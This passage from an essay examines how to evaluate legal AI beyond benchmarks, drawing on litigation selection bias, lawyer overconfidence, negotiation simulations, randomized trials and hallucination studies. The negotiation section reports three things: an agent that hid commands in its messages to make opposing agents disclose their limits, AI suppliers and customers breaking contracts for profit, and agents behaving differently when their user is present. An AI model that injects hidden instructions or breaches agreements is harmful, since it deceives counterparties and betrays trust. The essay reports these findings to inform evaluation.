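Here the right-hand side is 2/10, or 0.20. The gap between the estimates is 0.34 in the close case and 0.02 in the strong one. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, uses similar figures to show that the same difference in how the two sides read the facts produces a large gap in a close case and a tiny one in a clear case.

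This makes trial results a poor measure of drafting. Suppose two earn-out clauses each lead to 1,000 disputes. Suppose also that half of the close disputes go to trial, compared with only 2 percent of the clear ones, and that sellers win half of the close disputes that go to trial.

| | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the buyer would clearly win | 700 | 200 |
| Close disputes | 100 | 100 |
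| Disputes the seller would clearly win | 200 | 700 |
| Sellers' win rate if every dispute went to trial | 25% | 75% |
| Sellers' win rate in the 68 actual trials | 43% | 57% |

The strong clause is far better for sellers, but most of its advantage comes through settlements, which are usually private. With 68 trials for each clause, the remaining gap in trial results could easily be due to chance. A clause so clear that nobody disputes it wouldn't appear in the trial data.

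Research mostly confirms that trials are unrepresentative, but the direction of the bias varies. Klerman and Lee describe a study in which experts reviewed medical malpractice files. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for other claims, so trials made doctors look better than they were. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, judges for a time took jury verdicts even in settled cases. Juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty in litigated cases and 37 percent in settled ones. A study of New York City contingent-fee cases found little or no difference between litigated and settled cases.

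Priest and Klein's best-known prediction, that plaintiffs will win about half of trials under certain conditions, has received only modest support. They also assumed that about 99 percent of American cases settle, but later research suggests that about two-thirds do. Klerman and Lee conclude that researchers can still learn something from win rates, for example by comparing them over time. A firm that adopted an AI drafting tool could compare its win rates before and after, but it would have to check whether the tool had also changed which cases the firm settled.

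### What a winning brief shows

Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, looked for the effect of lawyers' written work in 444 federal employment cases. In each case, one side had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. They measured the briefs' length, style and citations, and trained programs to predict which briefs had won.

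A program could predict the results fairly well without reading the briefs. Employers filed 98 percent of the motions, and judges granted 76 percent of those. A program that used only which side had filed the motion was right about three-quarters of the time, scoring .481 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best program based on citations scored .477.

Tippett and colleagues regard the second score as evidence that legal research matters, because the program had no label for the side that wrote each brief. But the two sides tend to cite different cases, so the program could partly infer the side from the citations. One of its inputs was also the success rate of similar briefs filed by the same side. When Tippett and colleagues analyzed the two sides separately, the best scores were only .18 for briefs supporting a motion and .19 for briefs opposing one.

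Even those scores reflect both the lawyer's skill and the client's facts. One of the citations that best predicted the result was to a ruling that a personality conflict with a supervisor can be a lawful reason for firing someone. An employer's lawyer who cites it may have researched well, or may have a client whose facts match that case. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that the text of a brief can't separate the two.

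Yang and colleagues didn't use case results to decide whether rubrics or paired comparison works better. They considered asking lawyers which of two opposing briefs had won, but a grading method that did well on that test might be detecting the stronger case instead of the better brief. In Tippett's sample, a grader could be right about three-quarters of the time by always choosing the side that filed the motion. Similarly, an AI system that wrote briefs only for employers would win far more often than an equally good system that wrote only for employees.

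### How well lawyers predict their own cases

One way to allow for differences between cases is to compare each result with what the lawyer expected. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers with a case headed for trial to name the minimum result they would consider a win and estimate their chance of achieving it. Their average estimate was 64 percent, and 57 percent of them achieved their goal.

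The estimates had some predictive value, but much less than the lawyers thought. Lawyers who put their chances at 45 percent or less gave an average estimate of 27 percent and succeeded 48 percent of the time. Those who put them at 86 percent or more succeeded 70 percent of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice predicted no better than the rest. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail didn't reduce their overconfidence.

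In the follow-up interviews, about 66 percent of the lawyers reported that they had met their goal, nine percentage points more than had met the goals they originally gave. Of those who had missed their goal, two-thirds were somewhat or very pleased with the result. A firm that wants to compare matters handled with and without AI should therefore have its lawyers write down each goal at the start, rather than rely on asking them afterward how the matter went.

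Recorded goals are an imperfect measure because a lawyer who aims low will succeed more often. The study also lost 331 cases whose trials were postponed beyond its end date, so it provides little evidence about slow litigation. An answer key made from lawyers' predictions would include their overconfidence, and opposing lawyers in the same lawsuit would often produce keys that can't both be right.

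### Counting payoffs in negotiations between AI agents

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing a negotiation, deciding in advance how much each term is worth to each side, and then adding up what each negotiator gets. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition, led by MIT researchers, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the same OpenAI model. Each agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair.

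The researchers measured how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how many turns it took. Agents whose instructions emphasized warmth reached more deals and earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more.

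Averaging gains over only the signed deals can therefore reverse a ranking, much as counting only trials distorts win rates. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and gains $50 on each deal, while a dominant agent closes 60 of 100 and gains $65 on each. The dominant agent earns more per deal, but the warm agent earns more in total ($4,500 versus $3,900).

The agent that claimed the most value put hidden commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept, and then pressed them for those terms. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent for how the other agents said they felt about the negotiation. The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and reached a deal 81 percent of the time. It ranked near the top on value created, value claimed and the other side's satisfaction.

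A seller who will work for the buyer after the sale might care a lot about that satisfaction, while one who is retiring might not. The competition's organizers had to choose how much each measure counted, and the right weighting for a real client is contested.

Payoffs at signing also don't show whether the parties keep their promises. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate supply contracts, such as one for weekly catering, in a simulation with uncertain prices and spoiled goods. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. But about 15 percent of the time, an agent accepted a contract that it could expect to leave it worse off than no deal, a problem that a test counting only signatures would have missed almost entirely.

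In a separate part of the study, agents carried out contracts that the researchers had written. The table shows the results for suppliers. The cooperative customer kept its promises as long as the supplier did, and the other customer never paid.

| Supplier | Profit with a cooperative customer | Share of those contracts it broke | Profit with a customer who never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 28.9% | 0.0 |
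| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.7% | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 16.1% | −11.4 |
| Program designed to comply | 49.0 | 2.8% | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 5 earned more than Gemini 3.6 Flash from the cooperative customer but lost more to the customer who never paid, because it was slower to stop delivering. A ranking by profit therefore depends on who the agents trade with. The two most profitable suppliers beat the compliant program partly by breaking contracts. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 percent of its contracts with cooperative suppliers, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving everything.

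No court could punish a breach in the simulation, and the researchers told the agents only to maximize their payoff. Telling the agents not to break contracts first, or telling them they would deal with the same party again, greatly reduced breaches but also lowered payoffs. A law firm would want to know how an agent behaves under the firm's own instructions.

A client's presence can also change an agent's results. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) tested eight models in seven negotiation games, with and without the agent's user present. In a simple game of buying and selling, every model got a higher payout with its user there. In a negotiation over a service contract, the user's presence raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payout but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's.

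Clients may also fail to notice a bad result. In December 2025, 69 employees took part in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold goods for them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, but people with weaker agents didn't realize they were getting worse deals. The lawyers who were pleased despite missing their goals had at least set goals they could check.

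A fairer score compares what an agent got with what it could have got. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for supply contracts by comparing agents' results with those of a theoretically rational negotiator, and finds that more capable models capture more of the available gains. In a real company sale, the best achievable result isn't known. If the founder of the sensor company sells for $44 million, only the buyer knows whether it would have paid $47 million.

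### Randomized trials with law students

In a randomized trial, everyone gets the same tasks and chance decides who may use AI. This removes the differences between clients and cases that distort outcome data. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran an early trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. They graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 saved a lot of time but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

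Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They had 127 upper-level law students do six tasks, including writing a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint. For each task, a student used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources, o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and by 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview. Students using o1-preview analyzed the problems in more depth but also submitted some invented material. Students using Vincent AI submitted about as much invented material as those without AI.

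Both tools are now old, and the participants were students working on invented matters. Unlike a benchmark, though, the trials can measure what a person produces after reading, correcting or ignoring the system's suggestions. A system that scores well alone may help little if its users can't tell which parts of its output are wrong.

Blind grading keeps graders from deliberately favoring or punishing AI use, but it doesn't settle contested answers. Random assignment cancels out a grader's preference among defensible answers only if both groups give each answer equally often. Suppose a grader takes two points off every earn-out that measures the buyer's effort against the buyer's own practice. If half of each group chooses that standard, both groups lose one point on average and the comparison is fair. But if the AI tool steers its users toward the other standard and only 10 percent still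 choose the buyer's own practice, the AI group loses just 0.2 points on average. It would then seem 0.8 points better even if its drafts were no better.

Researchers can check for this by recording which standard each draft uses and comparing the groups within each standard. They can also include graders who prefer different standards. If the AI group's lead disappears among graders who favor the buyer's own practice, the tool has probably changed which answer people choose rather than how well they draft it.

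### How one tool could be wrong 33 or 10 percent of the time

Tests of tools already on the market have produced very different results. Stanford researchers found that an AI legal research tool from Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 33 percent of their questions. Thomson Reuters, which had promoted the tool as avoiding hallucinations, replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10 percent. Guha and colleagues suggest the choice of questions may explain the difference, but they can't check because the company didn't publish details of its tests.

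A simple example shows that both figures could be honest. Suppose the tool gets 5 percent of routine questions wrong and 45 percent of hard ones, such as questions based on a false premise. If 70 percent of a test's questions are hard, the error rate is:

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 5% = 33%

If only 12.5 percent of the questions are hard, the same tool has an error rate of 10 percent. The right mix for a law firm depends on what its lawyers ask the tool. A firm whose lawyers answer routine questions from memory and use the tool only for hard ones might see a higher error rate than either test found.

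Different definitions of an error could produce the same gap even if the questions didn't change. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers state the law wrongly, and another 23 state it correctly but cite a real case that doesn't support the statement. The error rate is 10 percent if a test counts only wrong statements of law, and 33 percent if it also counts citations that don't support the statement. A lawyer who plans to use the citation in a brief needs the second figure.

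The two sides could settle the dispute by each grading a sample of the other's questions and answers under both definitions of an error. The main cause would be the mix of questions if the error rates varied with the questions, or the definition if they varied with the graders. Contested answers could also be the cause, since a grader might mark a defensible reading of an unclear statute as an error.

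### What records of court sanctions can count

No vendor controls the evidence in court records. Judges have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases invented by an AI system. In a paper submitted in May 2025, Guha and colleagues mention more than 120 documented cases of AI-fabricated citations and law. The court records show that the problem occurs in real practice, where lawyers are supposed to check their work. They also include details that a benchmark lacks, such as whether the lawyer ignored a warning.

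Nobody can calculate an error rate from these records, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. 120 bad filings would be 1.2 percent of 10,000 but 0.012 percent of a million. The records also omit fabrications that nobody caught and those that a lawyer removed before filing. A rise in the count could mean that the tools got worse, that more lawyers used them, or that more judges checked citations.

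Sanctions also cover a narrow kind of mistake. Anyone can check whether a case exists, so a lawyer who cites an invented one has no defense. A weak efforts clause in an earn-out breaks no court rule, and it may hurt the seller years later in a private settlement. A system could therefore draft badly for sellers without ever leading to sanctions.

### Testing AI on an organization's own work

An organization knows what its own work is for, so it can ask whether it would use what an AI system produces. For example, a law firm could take 20 assignments that its associates finished last year and give them to two systems with the same score on public benchmarks. The firm's partners would read the memos without knowing which system wrote them, and decide whether they would have accepted each one from an associate.

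The partners accept 13 of the first system's memos and 8 of the second's. With 20 assignments, this gap could be due to chance, but the partners also write down why they sent each memo back. If most of the second system's rejected memos bury the main point under minor ones, the firm has found a weakness that the tied benchmark scores did not show.

The result applies mainly to firms with similar work and similar standards. Another firm might accept a memo that these partners would send back.

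Thomson Reuters has run a similar test on CoCounsel Legal, a product it sells. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 tasks, each of which would take a lawyer about six hours. One task, which a former antitrust partner at a large law firm wrote from his experience in practice, asks for a memo on a client's possible defenses to an antitrust complaint. The attorneys judged correctness, completeness, readability and whether the work as a whole was fit for professional use.

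CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, and the attorneys preferred its response to the expert-written reference answer on nearly 40 percent of tasks. Because there were only 50 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 percent. If the attorneys preferred the expert's answer on all the other tasks, CoCounsel lost about three times for every two wins, but if many of those tasks were ties, it did nearly as well as the expert or better.

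Alexander, a vice president at the company, doesn't say how many attorneys compared the answers or whether they knew which answer came from the product. Both details matter for contested work, because one attorney who likes the product's style could decide many of the comparisons, while several working blind would show how often they disagreed. The time saved is smaller than six hours minus eight minutes, because a lawyer still has to check the memo before sending it to a client.

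### What a firm could learn from its own matters

Each kind of evidence fills a gap that benchmarks leave, but each can also mislead.

| Evidence | What it adds to a benchmark score | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and settlements | Shows what clients gained or lost | Facts, judges and settlement affect the result |
| Simulated negotiations | Show how another party responds | The payoffs leave out some of what clients want |
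| Randomized trials | Show what changes when people use the tool | The tool may steer people toward answers the graders prefer |
| Records of errors in practice | Reveal failures that got past human checks | Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed |
| Tests on an organization's own work | Show whether that organization would use the output | The standard may not apply elsewhere |

A law firm could combine several of these by running a trial on live work. Suppose it handles 200 earn-outs a year and randomly picks 100 to start from an AI draft, with the clients' consent and full review by a lawyer. It records each client's goals first, then the hours spent, the errors found in review and any later dispute.

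The firm would learn fairly quickly whether the AI saves time. If the hours per draft typically vary by about two and the AI saves one hour, the firm would need about 63 deals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the saving, and it would have them in less than eight months. Detecting an effect on disputes would take much longer. If 5 percent of ordinary earn-outs lead to a dispute and the AI drafts cut that to 2.5 percent, the firm would need about 900 deals in each group. That would take nine years, plus the time for the disputes to arise, and the firm would have replaced the system long before then.

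Measuring how often the other side accepts the AI's clause without changes would be faster, but it could reward drafts that are worse for a seller. A buyer's lawyer will accept draft A, which leaves the buyer free to do as it likes, and object to draft C. The firm would have to record what each accepted clause gives the seller, so it would still need a way to grade the clauses.
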